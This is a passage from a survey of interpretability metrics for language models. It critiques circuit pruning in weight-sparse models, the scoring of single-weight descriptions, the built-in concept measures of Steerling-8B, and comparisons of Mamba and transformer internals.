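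Drori then tested whether the circuits show what the full model does. One task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and the same sentence about Leo with "he". In a nonsense version, the correct continuation was "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size does help to distinguish the two, but pruning had evidently assembled a behaviour the model had no reason to learn.

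Pruning also changed the role of some nodes. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another circuit, an attention head that originally focused on the name attended equally to every token after pruning.

The clearest evidence comes from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. On these sentences, a circuit can get the pronoun right either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, and the original model was right on about 81% of such sentences. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits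 were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences, so they must have followed the second rule, which means that the explanation a researcher obtained depended partly on chance.

One cause may be normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning removes most of the signal, and normalisation then amplifies what remains, so a few weak nodes can look sufficient. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the original model, the circuits became much larger. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem with an earlier design meant to produce clearer neurons, where normalisation amplified weak activations that still mixed several concepts.

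The type of ablation also has a large effect on circuit size. Drori mostly set nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their mean. For the pronoun task, zero ablation gave circuits of about 10 nodes and mean ablation about 100. The ratio between the two is not fixed, as a commenter on the post reported that zero ablation generally gave larger circuits in their own experiments. Drori accepts that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, so his criticism may apply less strongly to the original study.

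Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with values from other inputs the explanation treats as equivalent. Another commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate to make the circuit fail, so that a circuit would pass only if the discarded nodes did not matter. Drori recommends finding a good test of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm so that its circuits pass, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. He regards his results as evidence against the pruning algorithm, not against weight-sparse training.

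### Describing a single weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim try to describe where in ordinary text a single nonzero weight matters. This avoids both pruning and having to choose tasks. A language model writes the descriptions, as in automatic scoring of features.

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a collection of text, and find the positions where its predictions change most.
2. Show the surrounding tokens to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions in the form of short Python functions. Each function is true or false at every position in the text.
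3. Test each candidate by switching the weight on only where the function is true, and then only where it is false.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest score.

Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model and L₋ the loss with the weight switched off everywhere. Let L₁ be the loss when the weight is on only where the description is true, and L₂ the loss when it is on only where the description is false. Then

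recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the description is true at no more than half of all positions.

One weight in the sparse Python model is described as applying when the current token is "import" or "from". Removing the weight everywhere changes the average loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two words undoes the whole change, so recovery is 1. Restoring it everywhere else undoes none of the change, so the inverse is 0 and the score is 1. A weight in Pythia-70M, a dense model, has a less convincing description, which is a list of punctuation marks and brackets. Its recovery is 0.79 and its inverse is 0.19, so its score is the smaller of 0.79 and 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. That score of 0.79 is just above the threshold.

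Recovery and inverse sum to about 1 in both cases. We should expect this if a weight mainly affects the prediction at the position where it acts, because its total effect then splits between the positions that fit the description and those that don't. The inverse therefore adds little to the test. A description that is true everywhere would score a perfect 1, and only the limit on coverage excludes it.

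The limit also keeps the chance baseline low. A description that is true at a random 40% of positions recovers about 40% of the effect and scores 0.40, and no random description can be expected to score above 0.50. But the limit is generous, because a description that is true at 45% of positions can still pass if three quarters of the weight's effect occurs at those positions.

### How many weights pass

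With 100 candidate descriptions for each weight, one may fit the text by accident. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore rescored each chosen description on text that had not been used to write or select it. Their strictest test used ten separate samples of new text. A weight passed only if its average score was high enough and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

They sampled weights from the layers of neurons in four models. The sparse Python model comes from Gao and colleagues. Drori supplied two models trained on the same simple stories, one sparse and one dense. They describe these two as having the same architecture apart from the sparsity constraint.

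| Model | Text used to write the descriptions | New text | Strict test on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Of 1,000 nonzero weights in Pythia, about 120 have a description that works on the text it came from, 50 have one that works on new text, and 4 pass the strict test. Most of Pythia's apparent interpretability therefore came from fitting descriptions to a particular sample. Stable differences between weights accounted for 47% of the variation in its weights' scores, compared with roughly 85% to 90% in the sparse models.

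The two models trained on stories give the best comparison, because the text is the same. With stricter testing, the ratio between the sparse and dense models grows from 1.6 to 6.4, but the sparse model's lead stays at about 8 percentage points in every column. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's conclusion that stricter testing widens the gap therefore holds only for the ratio.

The paper's abstract gives a rate of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column of the table. The introduction gives 20% to 30% for weights whose removal has a large effect, and in the results the strict rate for these weights is about a quarter. The abstract's range may refer to a similar subset or to an earlier version of the analysis. For all nonzero weights, the relevant figures are 9.6% and 15.0%.

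These rates still depend on the procedure. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed them by up to about 30 percentage points. The ranking of the four models stayed the same after this change, and with other thresholds and numbers of candidates. As with feature scores, rates are therefore comparable only if they were measured with the same procedure.

A weight's score also depends on what its description is allowed to refer to. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the description could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the description could also refer to the previous eight tokens. Weights that depend on longer contexts or on meaning may fail for the same reason, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as lower bounds.

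They also argue that the great majority of parameters in a sparse model have an explanation if zeros are counted, since zeros do nothing. This is true, but counting zeros makes the share of explained parameters almost useless for comparing models. If 99% of weights are zero and 15% of the rest are interpretable, the share is 99.15%, compared with 99% if none of the rest are interpretable.

### What each measure covers

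| | Circuit size | Share of interpretable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The circuit for one task | A single nonzero weight |
| Behaviour covered | 20 chosen tasks | A broad sample of text like the training data |
| Who or what reads the model | Nobody; a program counts edges | A language model |
| Success | Few edges at a task loss of 0.15 | A description that predicts when the weight matters |
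| Left out | Behaviour outside the tasks | What the weight does and how weights work together |

A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other. The Python model contains a neuron that responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The language model described these weights separately, with different weights responding to numbers of one, two or three digits. These descriptions are more detailed than calling the neuron a number detector, but they don't explain how the rest of the model uses the neuron's output. At the average pass rate of 15%, only one or two of the nine weights would pass the strict test, though weights with larger effects pass more often.

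### Reading a dense model in its raw weights

Both measures use the trained weights as they are, which suits a sparse model better than a dense one. The residual stream of a dense transformer has no special axes, so edge counts and single-weight descriptions depend on a partly arbitrary choice of basis. In a sparse model, rotating the residual stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the sparsity constraint determines a basis.

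Single weights in a dense model also tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to separate from noise. In the dense models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled, almost no weight changed the loss by more than 0.0001. The sparse models had higher rates even among weights with effects of similar size, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap. But a dense model may divide one simple operation among hundreds of weights, none of which has a clear role alone. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept that raw weights are not a good basis for dense models, and hope to apply their method to a better basis once researchers find one.

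Dense models' low scores are fair if the goal is to measure whether someone can read the model as it stands. To measure how well anyone could understand it with the best available tools, researchers should be free to choose a different basis for each model. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an obvious candidate, though Gao and colleagues point out that earlier circuits built from them had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do, so neurons may be a reasonable choice for dense models even if single weights are not.

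Gao and colleagues also have evidence that sparse and dense models can work in similar ways. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This approach worked less well on a second task.

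The researchers used the sparse model's bracket counter to predict that long lists would mislead the model, and long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. If the sparse and dense models use the same method, a dense circuit with 16 times as many edges may need an explanation hardly longer than the sparse circuit's.

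## Steerling-8B: measures built into the model

Weight-sparse training makes a model's connections easier to trace, but researchers still have to find and describe its circuits afterwards. The company Guide Labs instead listed named concepts before training Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. It built the model so that every output score splits into contributions from concepts, plus a remainder. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

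In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model and propose four measures of its interpretability. They report that all four improve as models grow. They work for Guide Labs, so the company that develops the model also chose the measures and ran the tests. Guide Labs' first software release runs the model but omits the training code, which makes the experiments hard for outsiders to repeat.

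### Splitting an output score

The design comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model predicts a set of labelled concepts, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. A bottleneck version of the bank's network might estimate "steady income" and "history of missed payments", then compute the loan decision from those two estimates.

No fixed list covers everything a language model needs, so Steerling-8B has two more channels. In an ordinary transformer, the last layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers for each position in the text, and an output layer turns it into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B adds a concept module between these two layers that expresses the hidden state as a sum of three parts.

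- The known part combines 33,732 named concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned direction, and the module adds up the directions in proportion to the activations.
- The unknown part works in the same way, with 101,196 concepts that have no labels.
- The residual is whatever the other two parts leave over.

The output layer is linear, so each token's score is the sum of the three contributions. For example, the token "goal" might get 4 points from known concepts, 1.5 from unknown concepts and −0.5 from the residual, for a total of 5. The 4 points can be split further by concept, perhaps into 3 from "football matches" and 1 from "sports news".

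The three parts add up exactly to the hidden state, but this alone shows little. The residual is whatever the other two parts leave over, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts had random directions. The size of each part and whether the concepts are named correctly matter more.

### The four measures

The concept loss measures how well the module detects labelled concepts in new text. Labels apply to passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens, so the loss combines the module's activations on single tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage. If the activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is low when the probability is close to 1 for the passage's labelled concepts and close to 0 for the rest.

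The independence loss measures how strongly the known and unknown parts vary together from token to token. It is zero if the two parts have no linear relationship. If both parts carried the same information, credit for an idea could go to either.

Concept contribution is the share of an output score that comes from the known and unknown parts together.

Known concept alignment measures how well a concept's name and description match the tokens whose scores its direction raises most. Madsen and colleagues list these tokens for each concept, and a language model rates the match from 1 to 5. For "academic publishers", tokens such as "Penguin" and "ISBN" count as relevant.

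| Measure | Better | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | Training minimises it directly |
| Independence loss | lower | Training minimises it directly |
| Concept contribution | higher | Training encourages it indirectly, by making the unknown part reproduce what the known concepts miss and by randomly switching off the residual |
| Known concept alignment | higher | Not an objective in the main training |

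The last row needs qualifying because, in four short phases after the main training, Madsen and colleagues taught Steerling-8B to favour a concept's characteristic words whenever they added that concept's direction to the hidden state. Alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 over that whole later stage, so this training explains little of the score.

### What counts as a contribution

Let K, U and E be the contributions of the known part, the unknown part and the residual to one token's score. Then

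concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|)

and the model's figure is the average over many predictions. The table applies the formula to the example above and to two other tokens.

| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Net score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 5.5/6 ≈ 0.92 |
| Token 2 | 5 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
| Token 3 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 5 | 5.5/6 ≈ 0.92 |

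For token 2, the known and unknown parts cancel, so the net score equals the residual. Deleting every concept would leave this token's score unchanged, yet its concept contribution is almost the same as token 1's.

Token 3 gets nearly all of its score from concepts without names. The measure counts these as much as named ones, and the unknown part learns to reproduce whatever the known concepts fail to capture. If it did so perfectly, the residual would be zero and the measure would reach 1, however little the named concepts contributed. Counting only the known part in the numerator would distinguish the three tokens, with scores of 0.67, 0.45 and 0.08.

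People can name some of the unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode. But naming concepts after training is the kind of reverse engineering that the design should make unnecessary.

Madsen and colleagues show that removing the residual is another way to reach a perfect score, because it sets concept contribution to 1 by construction. When they tested this on models with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of choosing sensible continuations, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. They decided to keep the residual and note that the perfect score did not indicate a better decomposition.

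### Predicting the large model from small ones

The scaling study covers four families of models: autoregressive transformers, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which learn to restore tokens masked during training, each with and without the concept module. Each model with the module took between 10¹⁹ and about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train. Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, took 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the upper end of that range.

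Madsen and colleagues describe their results as covering three orders of magnitude of compute. The small-scale models with the module span only a 31-fold range, so the claim of three orders of magnitude depends on Steerling-8B. The autoregressive family has no model of that size.

Among the small models, all four measures improved with compute in both families. The concept and independence losses depended mainly on model size, while alignment depended mainly on the number of training tokens. Madsen and colleagues then fitted curves to the small models' results and extended them to Steerling-8B, once using total compute and once using model size and training tokens separately.

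| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

They summarise the first set of predictions as three close matches and one result better than expected. In the second set, however, the independence loss was two and a half times as high as predicted, although the type of curve used for that set had fitted the small models better. Contribution and alignment were close to the predictions in both sets.

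The match on concept loss is hard to interpret because the loss averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. In Madsen and colleagues' test, the model that labels the training text assigned about 8.3 concepts per passage. A predictor that gave every concept the same probability in every passage, 8.3/33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0023. A published value of 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025 before rounding, so it might be a third below this chance baseline or no better than it.

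The independence loss has a different problem, which is that it depends on the size of the activations. Halving every activation in both parts would make the loss 16 times smaller without making the parts any less correlated. The loss is also very sensitive to training settings. It rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to heavier masking and less help from the correct concept labels. Later, training the model to follow instructions raised it from 1.55 to 2.86, while contribution and alignment improved slightly.

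Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The module therefore doesn't prevent useful performance, but this comparison can't show how much it lowers scores, if at all.

### Testing the concept names on people

A language model produced the concept list by tagging millions of passages and naming clusters of similar tags. Such a model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept, they listed words that are unusually common in passages with that label. A word 100 times as frequent in passages about football as in the whole collection would rank high on the football list.

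In the first stage, nine people looked at word lists for 100 concepts, suggested names and rated how recognisable each concept was. Of their ratings, 55% were 4 or 5 out of 5 and 17% were 1 or 2. In the second stage, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
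| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

People clearly preferred the right names to the wrong ones, which provide a useful baseline. The language model's lead over human authors is less informative because the model had 50 to 100 of the original tags for each cluster, while participants had only the word lists.

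This study tests whether the names suit words in the training text. It didn't use Steerling-8B, so the results don't show that the model's football concept is active when the text is about football, or that anyone can use the concepts to predict what the model will write. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the naming procedure and not every concept.

They also cite the study in support of using a language model to rate alignment. The rater, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, is the same model that named the concepts, so it may rate its own names too highly. On a related task, judging whether a concept is present in a passage, people's ratings correlated with the model's and were about 0.4 points higher. This is somewhat reassuring, but rating the tokens that a concept direction promotes is a different task.

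### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues conclude that, by their measures, models become easier to understand as they grow. But the four measures mostly show that the concept module works as designed. Two of them are training losses, and larger models generally get better at whatever they are trained to do. A falling concept loss, for example, shows that the model has become better at classification, such as detecting that a passage is about football. If larger models were easier to understand, that would be a notable exception, since scale did not help people predict how neurons in vision networks behave, and making a transformer's weights sparser at a fixed size made it less capable.

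Alignment is stronger evidence, because the small models improved on it without being trained to. It can also reveal differences that ability scores don't. In one test, Madsen and colleagues gradually stopped feeding the correct concepts to the output layer during training. The model's benchmark results stayed the same, but alignment stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7.

Even perfect alignment would leave most of the model unexplained. The module makes up 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, compared with 89% in the smallest models. Learning that "football matches" added 3 points to "goal" doesn't explain how the earlier layers recognised a football match. Madsen and colleagues say that they guarantee answers to specific questions about an output and that they don't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

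A concept may also carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a concept named "sports" also encodes gender. Its numerical contribution would still be correct, but a reader would misunderstand what influenced the output. None of the four measures tests for this directly.

Concept contribution and alignment also do not show how well the model can be steered. After the main training, contribution was already 0.85 and alignment 3.73, yet about a third of the concepts, apparently rarer ones, never became active however strongly the researchers added their directions. Steering scored 1.02 out of 2 on a combined measure of expressing the concept and writing fluently, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Further training, including practice at responding to added concepts, raised the steering score to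 1.15 but barely changed contribution or alignment.

There are still good reasons to build measures into a model. Madsen and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on a finished model can find information the model never uses, and that autoencoders trained from different starting points find different features. Two equally accurate models can also yield contradictory explanations. Madsen and colleagues' own method fixes the concept list before training and places the concepts directly on the path to the output.

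Every model trained this way therefore has the same named concepts in the same place, whether it is autoregressive or a diffusion model. The comparison of six vision transformers had no shared list of concepts and needed a separate autoencoder for each model. Steerling's residual also shows the unexplained part of each output.

The common list helps compare only models that have the module. An ordinary transformer has no known part, unknown part or residual, so its concept contribution and independence loss are undefined. Madsen and colleagues write that a model with built-in interpretability should be measurably more interpretable than one without it, but we can't test that claim with these two measures.

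Researchers could adapt the other two measures to ordinary models. They could train a classifier on an ordinary model's final hidden state, using the same concept labels, and calculate its concept loss. They could then check which tokens the classifier's directions promote and rate their alignment. If both scores improved with scale as much as they do with the module, the gains would come from larger models representing topics more clearly, not from the module. The scaling study already includes the ordinary models this test would need.

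## Models with different internal parts: transferred tools and task-based tests

Steerling's measures need a concept module that ordinary models lack. Two ordinary language models can be just as hard to compare if they process text in different ways. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and uses the relevant ones. A recurrent model processes the tokens in order and carries forward a fixed-size memory, called its state. Mamba, a type of recurrent model called a state-space model, predicts text about as well as a transformer of similar size.

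Developers already combine attention and recurrent layers in one model. *M²RNN* (2026) describes one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers as common practice in production language models. Qwen3-Next, an example in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), has 48 layers that alternate between runs of recurrent blocks and attention blocks. A measure that works only for attention would not apply to most of the layers in such a model.

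### Which parts correspond

In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens and separate layers of neurons process each token. Mamba does both jobs in a single block. For one number in its state, the update has the form

new state = a × old state + b

where a and b depend on the recent tokens. Suppose the state is 5. At an unimportant word, a might be 1 and b might be 0, so the state stays at 5. At an important name, a might be 0.2 and b might be 3, so the state becomes 4. Nobody can work out from the 4 alone that the state used to be 5, whereas a transformer would still have separate records of both words. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it.

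| Transformer | Nearest part of Mamba |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Attention heads, which look up earlier tokens | Recurrent state, which summarises earlier tokens |
| Neurons that process each token | Hardly any counterpart |
| No counterpart in the standard design | Short convolution over four tokens |

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tried to match the neurons of Pythia-160M, a transformer, with the closest equivalent they could find in Mamba, the outputs of one of its activation functions. They found almost no similarity. A program that scores neurons could score both, but its two averages would describe different kinds of parts.

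### Tools that read the residual stream

Both designs have a residual stream, so tools that read or change it should work on either. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested this early on with Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent model.

One of the tools was steering. For each of seven behaviours, such as flattery or refusing requests, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not, then added this average to the residual stream. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. Among larger models, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 to steering for some behaviours but more consistently, so the choice between them may depend on whether someone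 wants strong or predictable control.

Recurrent models also have a recurrent state, which transformers lack, where researchers can intervene. Paulo and colleagues steered models through this state, which worked and slightly increased the effect when combined with ordinary steering. A comparison therefore has to specify whether it uses only the tools that the models share or also the tools that suit each model.

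Another of their tests shows that scores can differ for reasons unrelated to interpretability. The logit lens applies a model's output layer to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Mamba's early predictions looked much worse than RWKV's. Unlike RWKV, Mamba uses the same table of numbers to encode input tokens and to predict output tokens, so the lens tends to return the input token at early layers. The gap doesn't show which model's computation is easier to understand, and a transformer with a shared table could show the same effect.

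The tuned lens, which applies a small trained correction at each layer, gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer in both architectures. Its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

### Matching features

Since neurons did not correspond, Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia and Mamba. They ran both models on a million tokens and found, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature with the most similar activations. If autoencoders are inconsistent, even a perfect method would not give a correlation of 1, so they repeated the procedure within the transformer architecture.

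| What they matched Pythia's features with | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia with a different random start | 0.76 |
| Features from new autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Most of the gap between the correlation of 0.74 and a perfect 1 appears even when the language model stays the same. Retraining the transformer lowers the correlation by 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only another 0.02. The result is much more informative with these baselines than without them.

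The closest matches are mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Heap and colleagues showed that autoencoders can find token features even in transformers with random weights, so these matches may not reflect what the models learned. More complex features tend to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Matching does not show which model is easier to understand. It could help researchers score the same concepts in both models, but the scores would leave out whatever only one model represents, which might be the hardest part to explain.

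Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature of Pythia-70M. For each pair of features, they divided the number of tokens that activate both by the number that activate at least one. They counted a pair as aligned if this ratio was above 0.35, and the best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41.

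That cut-off comes from the observed range and has no chance baseline. If two unrelated features are each active on 1% of tokens, they should score about 0.005, so 0.35 would be a strong match. If each is active on half of all tokens, both will be active on a quarter and at least one on three quarters, which gives 0.33 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues counted any activation above zero and left a proper baseline to future work. Even for their best pair, most tokens that activated either feature activated only one of the two, which fits poorly with the near-perfect matches that Wang and colleagues found for simple features.

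Nagaraj and colleagues also describe a Mamba feature that responds to a jumble of web addresses, hyphens and foreign words, while its counterpart in Pythia responds only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated things. But Pythia's autoencoder had 32,768 features and Mamba's had 12,288, so Pythia's had more room to separate them. They used a public autoencoder for Pythia but had to train their own for Mamba, because they could find no robust public one for the middle layers. In this example, a difference between the autoencoders could easily be mistaken for a difference between the models.

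### The same task solved in different places

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared how different architectures solve one simple task. A model is given pairs of symbols followed by a query, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C". The final C is the query, the earlier C is the key, and the 3 after that key is the value the model should answer with.

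They trained small models on sequences with 32 pairs and applied the same intervention to each architecture.

1. Run the model on the original sequence and record the probability of the right answer.
2. Replace the key with another symbol, so that the model no longer has the information it needs.
3. Copy the original activations into this damaged run at a single position, at the input to the second layer, and check whether the right answer returns.

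If restoring the value's position repairs the answer, the first layer has already stored the link between key and value there, a method researchers call induction. If restoring the query's position repairs it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the largest models. Based is a design that combines short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation, and DeltaNet is another recurrent design.

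| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Value's position restored | Query's position restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The transformer and Based use two layers, one to store the link and one to look it up, while Mamba and DeltaNet appear to do the whole task in one. On their own, these results show where Mamba finds the answer but don't explain how it does so.

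Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers. When they shortened the convolution to cover only the current token, Mamba could no longer learn the task. Further interventions showed that the convolution links each key to its value and that the recurrent state handles only the retrieval. Mamba therefore does use a form of induction, but both steps happen within a single layer, so an intervention between layers cannot separate them. Wang and colleagues had found a compatible result in a trained language model, where the convolution causes Mamba to write information about a token into the state one position late.

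So the usual places to intervene in a transformer are the wrong places for this part of Mamba. On any measure based on how well researchers can locate the steps of a computation, Mamba would have scored poorly after the first experiment and much better after the second, even though the model had not changed.

An explanation of a model that mixes two kinds of layer needs to cover both. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid language models, the recurrent layers help build the query and the attention layers do the lookup. An account of the attention layers alone would show which positions they attend to but not why. The result held for two recurrent designs, although larger models build the query across several blocks.

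### Harder to understand, or less studied?

Claims that recurrent models are opaque often combine two ideas, that researchers have fewer tools for studying them and that they are inherently harder to interpret. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, call state-space models "a more opaque architecture" because they lack the explicit neurons that researchers have studied in transformers. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) contrasts the "rich ecosystem of interpretability tools" for transformers with the difficulties caused by the different flow of information in state-space models. More research could fill the gap in tools, but it would not remove any inherent difference in difficulty.

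Barez and colleagues note that researchers developed and tested most current methods on transformers that generate text one token at a time. This work has not addressed basic questions they list about recurrent models, including how the state stores and updates information, whether it shows superposition, and how to trace a cause through many updates. Researchers have applied steering, the tuned lens and the editing of stored facts to Mamba and RWKV with "varying success".

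Some obstacles are practical. Mamba normally runs on code optimised for speed, so Arora and colleagues had to load their trained weights into a plainer version before they could intervene inside a layer. Tools for the state itself are also recent; *WriteSAE* (2026) proposes sparse autoencoders for it.

Mohan and colleagues had to build substitutes for the parts their models lacked. They calculated how strongly each earlier token influences each later one through the state, producing a table that resembles a transformer's attention pattern. They used this table to summarise activations, then looked for groups of activations that respond strongly to changes in the state. Multiplying the activations in these groups by a constant, usually 2 or 5, improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

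An improvement like this shows that the tools have some practical value for state-space models, but it is weak evidence of detailed understanding. In the Mamba model studied most closely, the procedure selected 668 of 768 groups, so it amplified most of them.

Mohan and colleagues also tested where the models store facts. Disturbing the selected groups in Mamba raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) for all nine types of fact they tried, by 46% to 475%. The comparable test on a small GPT-2 lowered perplexity for seven of the nine. They conclude that Mamba stores its knowledge in relatively few overlapping places. However, they chose Mamba's groups by how sensitive those groups were to updates of the recurrent state, which GPT-2 does not have, so the two tests cannot have been the same.

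The architectures may still differ in how hard they are to interpret. A fixed-size state has to overwrite or compress earlier information, and compressed information may be harder to separate into clear features. But compression could also help. Paulo and colleagues initially expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer, because all the information the model retains passes through one place. Their residual-stream results did not support this expectation, nor did they settle whether a compressed state makes models easier to understand in general.

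Low scores don't settle the question either, because they are only lower bounds on how well someone could understand a model. A better test would give teams the same amount of time to develop tools for each architecture, then compare how quickly their scores improve. If the scores for Mamba levelled off well below the transformer's after several rounds, the case for a real difference would be stronger.

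Even small changes to a transformer's architecture can alter what a tool measures. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several groups of neurons, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that replacing one activation may change which experts the later layers select. The result then combines the effect of the activation with the effect of switching experts, so an ablation score from such a model is not directly comparable with one from a model that uses all its neurons for every token.

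### A score that needs only activations

One way to compare models with different internal parts is to score their activations as a whole. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021) proposed such a score, introspectability, in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*. It measures how much a network's activations differ between classes of image.

For each class, one runs the network on images of that class, joins the activations of all layers into one long list, and averages the lists. With N classes and average lists Φ₁ to Φ_N, the score is

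introspectability = (2 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ D(Φ_c, Φ_k)

The sum covers every pair of classes, and D is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a higher score means that activations differ more between classes.

Suppose a network has two neurons, with average activations of (4, 3) for cats, (3, 4) for dogs and (0, 5) for lorries. The distances are 0.04 between cats and dogs, 0.40 between cats and lorries, and 0.20 between dogs and lorries, so the score is 0.21. A network with a separate neuron for each class might have averages of (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), which give a score of 1, the maximum for these activations.

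The second network looks easier to understand because each neuron has an obvious meaning, but this does not affect the score. If we rotate its activations so that every neuron responds to all three classes, the distances stay the same and the score is still 1. This insensitivity to rotation is useful for comparing architectures with different axes, but it also means that the score does not measure whether anyone can understand the individual parts.

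Even when classes are separated, they may not be understandable in any basis. A network could distinguish cats from dogs by a faint pattern that one type of camera leaves in the image. The class averages would be far apart, but nobody could tell from the score what the network had used.

The score can change considerably even when the network's output does not. Adding 5 to every activation in the second example gives (10, 5, 5), (5, 10, 5) and (5, 5, 10), and the score falls from 1 to 0.17, although the next layer could subtract the 5 and leave the output unchanged. Layers with many or large activations also count for more in the joined list. Comparing Mamba with a transformer would require deciding whether to include the recurrent state in the list and how much weight to give it.

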